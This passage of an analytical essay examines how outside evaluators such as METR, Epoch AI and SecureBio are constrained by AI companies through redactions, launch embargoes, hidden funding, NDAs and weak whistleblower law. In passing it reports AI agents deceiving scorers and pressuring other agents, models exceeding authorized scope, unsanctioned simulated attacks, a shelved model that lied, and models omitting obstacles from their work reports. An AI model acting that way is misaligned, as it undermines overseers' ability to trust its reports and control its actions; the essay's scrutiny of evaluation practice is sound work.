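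Nobody outside OpenAI could run such a test on its research model. The investigators concluded that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. That conclusion rests largely on the kind of evidence that first misled Anthropic, though it may well be right.

### Redactions and edits

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations. The investigators replaced some of the others with marked paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, details of how the investigators estimated gaps in the transcripts, and some context about how it trained and used the research model. The cut about training is probably the most important because it concerns the cause of the behavior, which the agreed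 questions already left out.

In a redaction statement at the top, the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted". They also marked many of the cuts in the text, which is much more helpful than METR's general assurance about its GPT-5.6 Sol report.

The investigators also disclosed edits that had nothing to do with secrets. OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times in August, and its feedback led them to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Wijk and colleagues did not repeat METR's earlier assurance that OpenAI's review had left the tone unchanged.

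OpenAI appears to have had no right to demand these edits, and many may have improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the visitors did. But readers can't tell whether the edits made any passages milder, or which ones. Emphasis matters in a report this long because most people will read only the first few pages.

OpenAI also saw the investigators' drafts, so it could write its own report knowing what they would say. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not respond to it, and checking its claims was out of scope.

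### The dispute over independence

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed its own analysis, and promises an "independent" report from METR and Redwood Research. Some readers objected to the word "independent", arguing that the team was too small, the scope was too narrow, and no other industry would use the word for an investigation whose results the company under investigation could redact. One critic praised the investigators but thought OpenAI was getting the publicity value of an independent investigation without real scrutiny. This critic wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating accidents, with a law requiring it if necessary.

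Others replied that the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version, and pointed to the two extra visits. The report contains much that a company would have had little reason to publish on its own, such as agents pressing other agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. It is harder to know how much OpenAI would have disclosed without the investigators. OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, but by then the investigators had visited once and sent the company a draft.

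The investigators disclosed in a footnote that outside pressures had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They wanted to keep METR on good terms with companies, as in the spring pilot, and knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

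This disclosure supports the critics more than the defenders, although it also makes the report easier to trust. The investigators admitted that a concern other than accuracy had influenced the text, and readers don't know which parts it affected. There is no sign that they changed a conclusion to please OpenAI.

Under Anthropic's stricter definition of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the investigators depended heavily on the company operationally, though only for six days. They worked in its offices, on data it had collected, and used its model for most of the analysis.

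The investigators can fairly be called independent, since they had no stake in OpenAI and reached their own conclusions, but the word doesn't fit their investigation well, because OpenAI chose the dates, controlled the data and could have declined to invite anyone back. If the second draft had pointed to something much worse than cheating on a test, OpenAI could have ended the visits there. The investigators would then have reported honestly that their data was incomplete, and few readers would have guessed what was missing.

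### What METR had asked for

METR's proposal of 28 July was far more ambitious than the agreement METR reached a day later. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. These researchers would look for the training runs that had reinforced the misbehavior and judge whether the company's planned fixes addressed the cause.

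Finding the cause of an incident requires much more than transcripts. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred there. METR also recommended ablation experiments, in which a company retrains a model without part of its training data to see how its behavior changes. This could show whether a particular part of the training caused the problem.

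METR accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public and other parties the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a decent first stage in that sense, because it took four weeks from agreement to publication and answered most of the factual questions. METR doesn't appear to have published a second stage that deals with training. Without one, the public has a detailed description of what the agents did but no outside account of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

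### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own incidents, which now numbered four. The announced terms are closer to METR's proposal in several respects, but Anthropic left important points open.

| | METR's July proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
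| Running the models involved | Yes, including attempts to reproduce the behavior | Not the main model | Not disclosed |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Training data | Searches, and ideally ablation experiments | Out of scope | Not disclosed |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
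| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement |

Access to other transcripts is probably the most valuable concession, because it could let METR examine whether the incidents belong to a broader pattern, which the investigators at OpenAI were not allowed to do. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but under the agreement as announced, an extension needs Anthropic's consent.

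Having to share transcripts with METR, an outside investigator, led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident before the agreement was announced. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling the transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, apparently by accident, and this set contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

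The announced agreement doesn't cover every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentioned a planned METR review alongside the company's own incidents and a separate one that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported while testing Claude Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic said the METR investigation covered the four incidents from Anthropic's own tests, and that Anthropic itself would assess the one the institute had reported.

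Anthropic also released the full transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which it considered the most worrying of the four. Any researcher can now check Anthropic's interpretation of that incident without signing an NDA. OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations from its agents' reasoning, though its case was harder because it involved over a thousand transcripts and a secret research model.

Neither party appears to have published the agreement, and Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether it can redact or veto METR's report. The access terms are little guide to this, since deep access came with heavy redaction in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The incident agreement predates Anthropic's new approach to evaluators, as does the engagement of Jurkovic and colleagues, which came with a veto. METR may have negotiated better terms for the incidents, but the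 public has no way of knowing.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR had listed no report on the Claude incidents among its updates by 23 November, and its front page featured none on 5 December. METR may simply be using the extra time Anthropic offered, or the two sides may still be discussing redactions.

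## Timing: launch dates, embargoes and hidden funding

Anthropic announced METR's investigation, so outsiders can at least count the weeks since then. When a nonprofit tests an unreleased model, outsiders usually don't know there are results to wait for. OpenAI's published contract clauses keep results from a non-public model secret until OpenAI releases that model, so the nonprofit is under embargo until launch.

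A nonprofit's embargo lasts until the launch, which the company can bring forward, postpone or cancel, whereas a journalist's embargo normally ends on a set date. An earlier launch leaves less time for testing, and a later one delays results that may already be finished.

### How publication dates compare with launch dates

METR published its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the days OpenAI launched those models. Outside results for GPT-6 Astra appeared in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on tests by Apollo Research and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published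 its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) a day later.

| Model | Launch | Outside findings | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR, own report | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR, own report | 19 November 2025 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | AISI and Apollo Research, in the system card | 3 September 2026 | None |
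| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | AISI, own report on unsanctioned attacks | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | AISI, own report on hacking ability | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | SecureBio, own report | 2 December 2026 | 15 days |

No findings came out before a launch. The dates can't show who caused the later delays. The testers may have needed the time to finish writing, OpenAI may have been reviewing their texts, and AISI may have run some of its hacking tests after the launch. But OpenAI had SecureBio's final report on 13 November, and SecureBio's own public account came out 19 days later.

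When findings are published on launch day, nobody outside the company and its testers can use them to argue for delaying the launch. They also compete for attention with the company's own announcement, which is shorter and easier to quote.

Findings published after a model's launch can miss the period when people form their first opinion of it. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It cited a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, that checks whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI ran simulated hacking tests with Astra's cyber filters turned off and found that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

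Both results can be true, because the tests were different. But a customer who chose the model in its first three weeks would have seen the 0% on the launch page and would have had to search a long system card for anything from AISI. (AISI's section there may have included this finding.)

Launch dates also limit the time outsiders have for testing, especially for checking the last fixes before a launch. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 only a week before its release. In April 2026, AISI was unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

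### The hidden sponsor of FrontierMath

In the dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, the embargo covered who had paid for the work. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for the benchmark so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The best models solved about 2% of them. Epoch AI's first paper on the benchmark did not mention OpenAI, which had funded the work.

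OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned these problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model on them and publish the scores, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI was therefore the only AI company that could run the benchmark in-house.

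The contract also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and announced a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. Epoch AI then added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

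The benchmark had about six weeks to build a reputation for independence before OpenAI's involvement became public, which happened only when OpenAI was ready to benefit from that reputation. The timing may have been accidental, since large companies are often slow to approve requests, but OpenAI had Epoch AI's request the whole time.

### What the mathematicians knew

Many of the contributors did not know that OpenAI was paying. They had signed their own NDAs, but these covered only the problems. A contractor complained publicly in January 2025 that contributors had not been told about the funding and that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

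Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI soon acknowledged that nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. A mathematician who didn't want to work for any AI company could have declined on that information alone.

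Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organization had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. This doesn't quite match Besiroglu's earlier statement that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from a lab without naming it. Either way, disclosure in December came too late for the contributors, who could have used the information only before they handed over their problems.

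### An unwritten promise and an unfinished check

Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Critics wanted it in writing, although one contributor pointed out that outsiders couldn't check a written promise either. Even with a ban on training, a company can run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep whatever changes raise the score.

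Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this in statements collected by the forum user bruce. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, had downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at o3's results on them only after choosing the final version. Only OpenAI has the records that could confirm this.

A holdout set, meaning problems kept back from OpenAI, would have allowed an independent check. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that such a set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, then explained that Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

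The planned set was also weaker than it sounded. OpenAI would receive the 50 questions without the solutions, but a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. On a set of 50, a model that can really solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% (the 95% range). That is precise enough to distinguish 25% from the old record of 2%, but not reliably from 15%.

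When Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3, it came third, behind a model that scored between 15% and 19%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had used a prerelease version in December and that the set of problems had changed since. The lower score is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but it does show that people could learn little from the December figure about the model they would eventually get.

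The critic Gary Marcus called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful". The evidence about the score doesn't fully support that description, and the score may well have been honest. The complaint about disclosure is much stronger, because neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI disputed the basic facts.

### How Epoch AI has disclosed company money since

In its apology, Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. In June 2025 it added that it would keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and clearly name each benchmark's funders when releasing it.

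Its public record since then is fairly good. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists work with these companies:

- OpenAI: the original benchmark in 2024/25, then a FrontierMath data audit and work on a verifier for a newer set of problems, both in 2026
- Google DeepMind: a joint report in 2024/25, model evaluations in 2025, and an evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026
- xAI: model evaluations in 2025
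- Anthropic: a small pilot for a benchmark in 2024

The list gives years but no amounts for this work, and Epoch AI may leave out engagements under $30,000. Donations probably matter more to its budget, since Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 alone. But readers can't calculate how much of Epoch AI's income comes from the companies whose models it tests, or tell from the year alone whether it disclosed an engagement before or after publishing the results.

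The disclosure about FrontierMath is now easy to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The disclosure still matters because OpenAI advertised a 98% score on Tier 4, the hardest set, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Three months earlier, Epoch AI had updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's data audit may be connected to that update, but the one-line entry on the funders page doesn't explain what the audit involved.

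Epoch AI has applied its new rules to a newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Companies can pay to use the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI commits to granting access uniformly and giving no one exclusive access. Its criteria for choosing partners now include whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, which wasn't in the June 2025 version. Full independence isn't a requirement, so Epoch AI could still accept a partner that wanted some control.

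### When a model never launches

In June 2025, Epoch AI was considering testing models before release, but it worried that NDAs would prevent it from sharing what it learned. That risk is greatest when an AI company cancels a model's launch.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI found the problems in internal testing (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

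No outside evaluator appears to have published anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to launch in October and then cancelled, and it isn't publicly known whether any had access to it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch. On the same schedule, outside evaluators would have received GPT-6.1 Astra between 9 September and 9 October, depending on the launch date, so some could have started testing it before the cancellation. If they did, their results are still confidential under OpenAI's published clauses.

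Those results would help people judge the next model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI, in its system card highlights, reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Readers have no published figure for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with this. With one, they could ask whether OpenAI had largely fixed the deception or only reduced it to a level it was willing to ship.

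OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining its decision, although it did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) also credited OpenAI but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Jackson mentioned that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns, so there may be more like this one.

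A cancelled launch has much the same effect as the silent exit in METR's pilot. Companies are most likely to shelve the models with the worst problems, so the worst outside findings are the most likely to stay secret. A shelved model is less dangerous to the public than one on sale, so it is fair to care less about it, but researchers would still want to know what kind of training produced a deceptive model, particularly if the company trains its successor in a similar way.

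### Whether a time limit would be better

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good argument for embargoes. One of its tests measures whether an agent will help someone get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's outer filters disabled, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. (With the production safeguards on, every variant had refused throughout.)

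If SecureBio had published in October, its figure would have been wrong for the model OpenAI launched and might have helped people looking for weaknesses. Waiting until December let it publish both the fault and the fix. OpenAI evidently tolerated this, even though it could have kept the early figure secret under a strict reading of its definition of non-public models. SecureBio may have signed different terms, or OpenAI may have treated the variants as one model because they shared the same underlying version.

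Embargoes can keep preliminary results private until they are checked, keep information from attackers and protect launch plans, but none of these reasons justified hiding OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. The payment wasn't a preliminary result that might turn out to be wrong, and disclosing it would not have helped attackers. At most, competitors would have learned that OpenAI was interested in mathematics, which they could have guessed.

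There are good reasons to embargo findings, but they get weaker with time. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish. A testing contract could similarly let the nonprofit publish at launch or 90 days after it reports its findings, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit wouldn't have changed anything for SecureBio, because its preliminary report was dated 30 October and the limit would have run until 28 January 2027, long after the launch. But if a nonprofit had reported on GPT-6.1 Astra on 20 September, it could publish on 19 December.

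Companies could respond to such a limit by sharing models later, which would leave even less time for testing, or by refusing to share them. On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give AISI access to their new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently didn't cut it off for long, if at all. But a nonprofit has less influence than a government institute, and if it insists on a deadline, it may lose its place to another nonprofit that doesn't.

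Assessments that aren't tied to launches, like METR's spring pilot, avoid some of these problems. They can cover models that never go on sale, and no launch date cuts the testing short. But they are less useful to someone deciding whether to use a model released a week after the testing ends, so nonprofits would still need to test before launches.

A more modest change would be to end the embargo when the company announces that it has cancelled a launch, since there would be no launch plan left to protect. The company could still ask for time to fix a weakness that the model shares with its public models, and could redact details of how it trained the model. Keeping the outside testers' findings secret permanently would be harder to justify.

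## What nonprofit staff may not say

When an embargo ends, a nonprofit can publish the findings its contract allows. Its staff usually know much more, and the duty of secrecy also covers what they say in interviews, on social media and to friends at other organizations.

### How a company's NDA reaches individual researchers

An NDA binds those who sign it. If METR signs one with OpenAI, a METR researcher usually isn't a party to it, so OpenAI's contractual claim over a leak would be against METR. METR therefore has to make sure its staff follow the NDA's terms. Organizations normally do this with a confidentiality clause in each employment contract, backed by an internal policy, training and limits on who can see what. A researcher who leaks information may lose their job, and their colleagues may lose access to OpenAI's models.

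METR's employment contracts don't appear to be public, but METR has described its policy as it stood on 17 February 2026. The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". It covers information about the models METR tests and about its relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. Staff begin the names of Slack channels and documents with the level, and they must explicitly mark a document for external sharing before they can share it outside METR.

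The rules are strictest for non-public models. Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or read its output, and they work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code. They call the model by its codename, such as "playful-panda", and its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. That way, they don't have to change how they talk when someone else walks in. Restricting access also makes mistakes harder to catch, because a skeptical colleague on another project can't read the transcripts.

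METR checks new hires' backgrounds and references, then trains them one-to-one. During training, they practice answering sensitive questions in live mock sessions. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR logs slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

METR also did not name a model developer when it disclosed the theft of an access key on 31 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used the key for three weeks. The developer had supplied the credits free of charge.

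### Answers that give something away

The policy warns staff about easy ways to disclose sensitive information by accident, such as putting it in the title of a meeting, which then appears on the screen outside the room.

A less obvious mistake is to confirm that METR does not have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks a researcher about five companies' unreleased models. If the researcher answers "no" for four of them and "I can't comment" for the fifth, the journalist has learned which company is working with METR. Refusing to comment protects the secret only if staff also refuse when METR has no access.

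METR also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics where they may have inside knowledge. On these sites, people bet on questions such as whether an AI model will pass a certain test by June, and the price is an estimate of the probability. A researcher who has just watched an unreleased model pass the test could reveal the result by betting on "yes", especially under their own name. If the bets are for real money, the researcher would also be taking money from people who couldn't have known the result.

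The broadest rule is that staff may comment on AI companies using only public information. METR allows specific points, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model more capable than another's. Except in official communications, it asks staff to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a model that can do a certain task. A METR researcher would find it hard to say this honestly without thinking of the secret models they have seen, and listeners would reasonably treat it as inside information.

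### What the rule costs public debate

Suppose a legislative committee is considering safeguards against AI agents that can break into a company's network without human help. A lobbyist testifies that no model can do this and none will for two years. Another witness, a nonprofit researcher, tested an unreleased model last week, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

The researcher can't tell the committee that the lobbyist is wrong, but can cite published results, which are older and less alarming, and add that progress has been fast. A commentator who has never seen an unreleased model can contradict the lobbyist as forcefully as they like, but has no evidence. The committee therefore hears confident guesses from the lobbyist and the commentator and a cautious remark from the researcher, without knowing that the researcher has seen unpublished results that answer the question.

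The rule does the most harm when private evidence would change people's minds. If the evidence agrees with what is already public, little is lost, because the researcher can make the same point from public sources. Few outsiders have seen as much private evidence as the METR staff who worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*.

There are still good reasons for the rule. People who work with secrets every day can forget which facts are public, and an opinion can reveal a fact even if the speaker never mentions it. If staff commented freely, companies would probably share less with nonprofits, and the researcher at the hearing would have had nothing to add. The rule also keeps experts from making public claims that nobody can check.

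The rule seems sensible for individuals, provided that important findings can still come out in official reports. That depends partly on the companies, which can delay, redact or sometimes block those reports. The rule also allows criticism, such as Cotra's argument for publishing as much evidence as possible.

### Promises to a former employer

Some evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess, and may have personally agreed to limits on what they can say when they left. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and CEO, previously worked at OpenAI, where she helped develop safety targets and evaluated code models for misalignment before release, according to her METR staff profile.

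In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces its main terms. Signers promised never to make disparaging statements about OpenAI "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI’s reputation", and to keep the agreement itself secret. OpenAI threatened to take back equity that people had already earned, or to stop them from selling it, if they refused. The equity was often worth millions of dollars. (According to a former employee who was there in 2017, the threat applied only to people who joined or left later, from about 2019.)

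An NDA restricts the disclosure of confidential information, so an evaluator who has signed one can still criticize a company based on its published documents. A non-disparagement clause can forbid that criticism too. An evaluator who has signed both and takes them literally can't say anything unfavorable about the company.

The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and an early version counted at least six possible signers who were working on safety evaluations. Several people on the list replied that they had never signed, including Chris Painter, then METR's head of policy.

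Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, value the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* reports that it made up 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, Kokotajlo remained free to criticize OpenAI, but he was still bound by an NDA.

Barnes did sign. In a comment under the LessWrong post, she wrote that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that lawyers had since told her the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She wrote that the money had never influenced her decisions, but that having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted companies to see that she kept her promises and could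 be trusted with confidential information. An evaluator who needs access to companies can therefore feel bound by a promise even if a court might not enforce it.

Soon after the terms became public, OpenAI announced that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. Former employees received a memo, quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, saying that OpenAI had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so.

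OpenAI told Barnes by email that it would release her, but her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so she wasn't sure whether the email had legal force. Another former employee noticed that OpenAI had released them from the promise not to criticize it but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone they were free to speak. Others may have stayed quiet for the same reason, which would help explain why only five people had publicly reported a release when the post came out. Piper, who was in touch with many former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone.

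A lawsuit against a safety researcher over fair criticism now seems very unlikely, and Barnes thought it would be against OpenAI's own interests. In her experience, other things do more to keep researchers and company employees quiet:

- Confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company.
- Companies have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate, enforce confidentiality more strictly, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.
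- Many researchers want to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

All three apply to a nonprofit's staff whether or not they ever worked at OpenAI, and no release letter removes them.

### Who may lawfully warn about a danger

Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers from retaliation by the organization that employs or pays them. That protection doesn't fit outside evaluators, because the company they would report isn't their employer. The company can still retaliate by suing the nonprofit for breach of contract, ending its access or choosing another evaluator next time.

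*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a US bill of the same name, describes how an evaluator's staff might see a company report its test results selectively, misrepresent them to a regulator, or design an evaluation that predictably understates what a model can do. The main laws and proposals would treat a nonprofit researcher who reported this quite differently from a company employee.

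| Law or proposal | Who gets protection from the company | An outside evaluator's staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Its employees | Probably not |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Its employees and independent contractors | No, unless the company pays them for their work |
| Great American AI Act, a US discussion draft | Its employees and independent contractors | No, but licensed auditing organizations could refer violations to prosecutors |
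| EU whistleblower directive | Its workers, and people working for its contractors and suppliers | Possibly |

California's *SB 53* bars developers of the most advanced models from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify who the employer must be, and METR researchers assess such risks. A bold lawyer could therefore argue that a company's NDA with METR is void insofar as it stops a researcher from reporting those dangers.

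The rest of the law makes this argument look weak. For example, developers must inform all covered employees of their rights, which they can hardly do for another organization's staff. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations.

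Even company employees have limited protection when they warn about a danger that breaks no law. The law protects these warnings only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also counts only certain causes, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

California's general whistleblower law, which applies to all employees in the state, may help a little. It forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting suspected violations of the law to the government. On a plain reading, a nonprofit in California couldn't fire a researcher for reporting to the government that an AI company had broken SB 53. But the company could still stop working with the nonprofit.

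The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, has a similar gap. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. That standard is much easier to meet than California's. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Even a company that pays its evaluators usually pays the organization, not the researcher.

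Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of an employer to include a company that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract. They cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a law protecting whistleblowers at public companies also covers the employees of those companies' contractors. This precedent supports their proposal only partly, because the workers in that case complained of retaliation by their own employer, while evaluators mainly need protection from a company that doesn't employ them.

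The federal protections were still proposals in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Senators had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, its best chance of a vote. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American AI Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes narrower protection that covers only reports of violations of federal AI law. But that draft would also let licensed auditing organizations refer violations to the US attorney general. A licensed nonprofit could then report a company openly as an organization, without an individual researcher taking the risk.

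EU law looks more promising for evaluators. The EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) covers people who work under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. This could well include staff of a firm hired to test a company's models, but whether a nonprofit in an unpaid partnership counts as a contractor or supplier is less clear. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, considered existing whistleblower protection limited. They recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel, which it has since done.

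Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects someone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would allow this when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

For now, an evaluator's staff in the US can most safely disclose a confidential finding if the company agrees or a legal order requires it. A legislative committee with subpoena power could order the researcher in the earlier example to answer. But the committee would have to know what to ask, and under rules like METR's, the researcher couldn't even confirm that they had tested the model.

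## Papers written jointly with company employees

A nonprofit researcher who can't disclose a company's secrets on their own can sometimes publish them together with the company's researchers. The employees know which details are sensitive, can supply data and computing power, and can argue for publication inside the company. But the text is no longer the nonprofit's alone, and the company gets a say over it even if the nonprofit's contract doesn't grant one.

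### How a company gets a veto without asking for one

When company employees co-write a paper with a nonprofit, their employment contracts normally make the company the owner of what they write at work and require them to get internal approval before publishing. By contrast, when METR writes its own report on an OpenAI model, OpenAI can block or cut the text only because METR agreed to this by contract.

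A company can stop a jointly written paper through its own staff, even if the nonprofit never signed an approval clause. Journals expect every author to approve the final version, and the preprint server arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, requires the submitter to confirm that all co-authors have consented. An employee whose company has refused approval can't consent without risking their job.

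The company's influence is also harder to see in a joint paper, because there is no independent draft to compare with the final text. METR had such a draft, so it could report that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions. If a company employee writes the first version of a joint paper's abstract and leaves out a worrying result, there is no redaction to disclose. The employee may have left the result out for good scientific reasons or because managers would have objected to it, and may not be sure which.

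### Who owns the text

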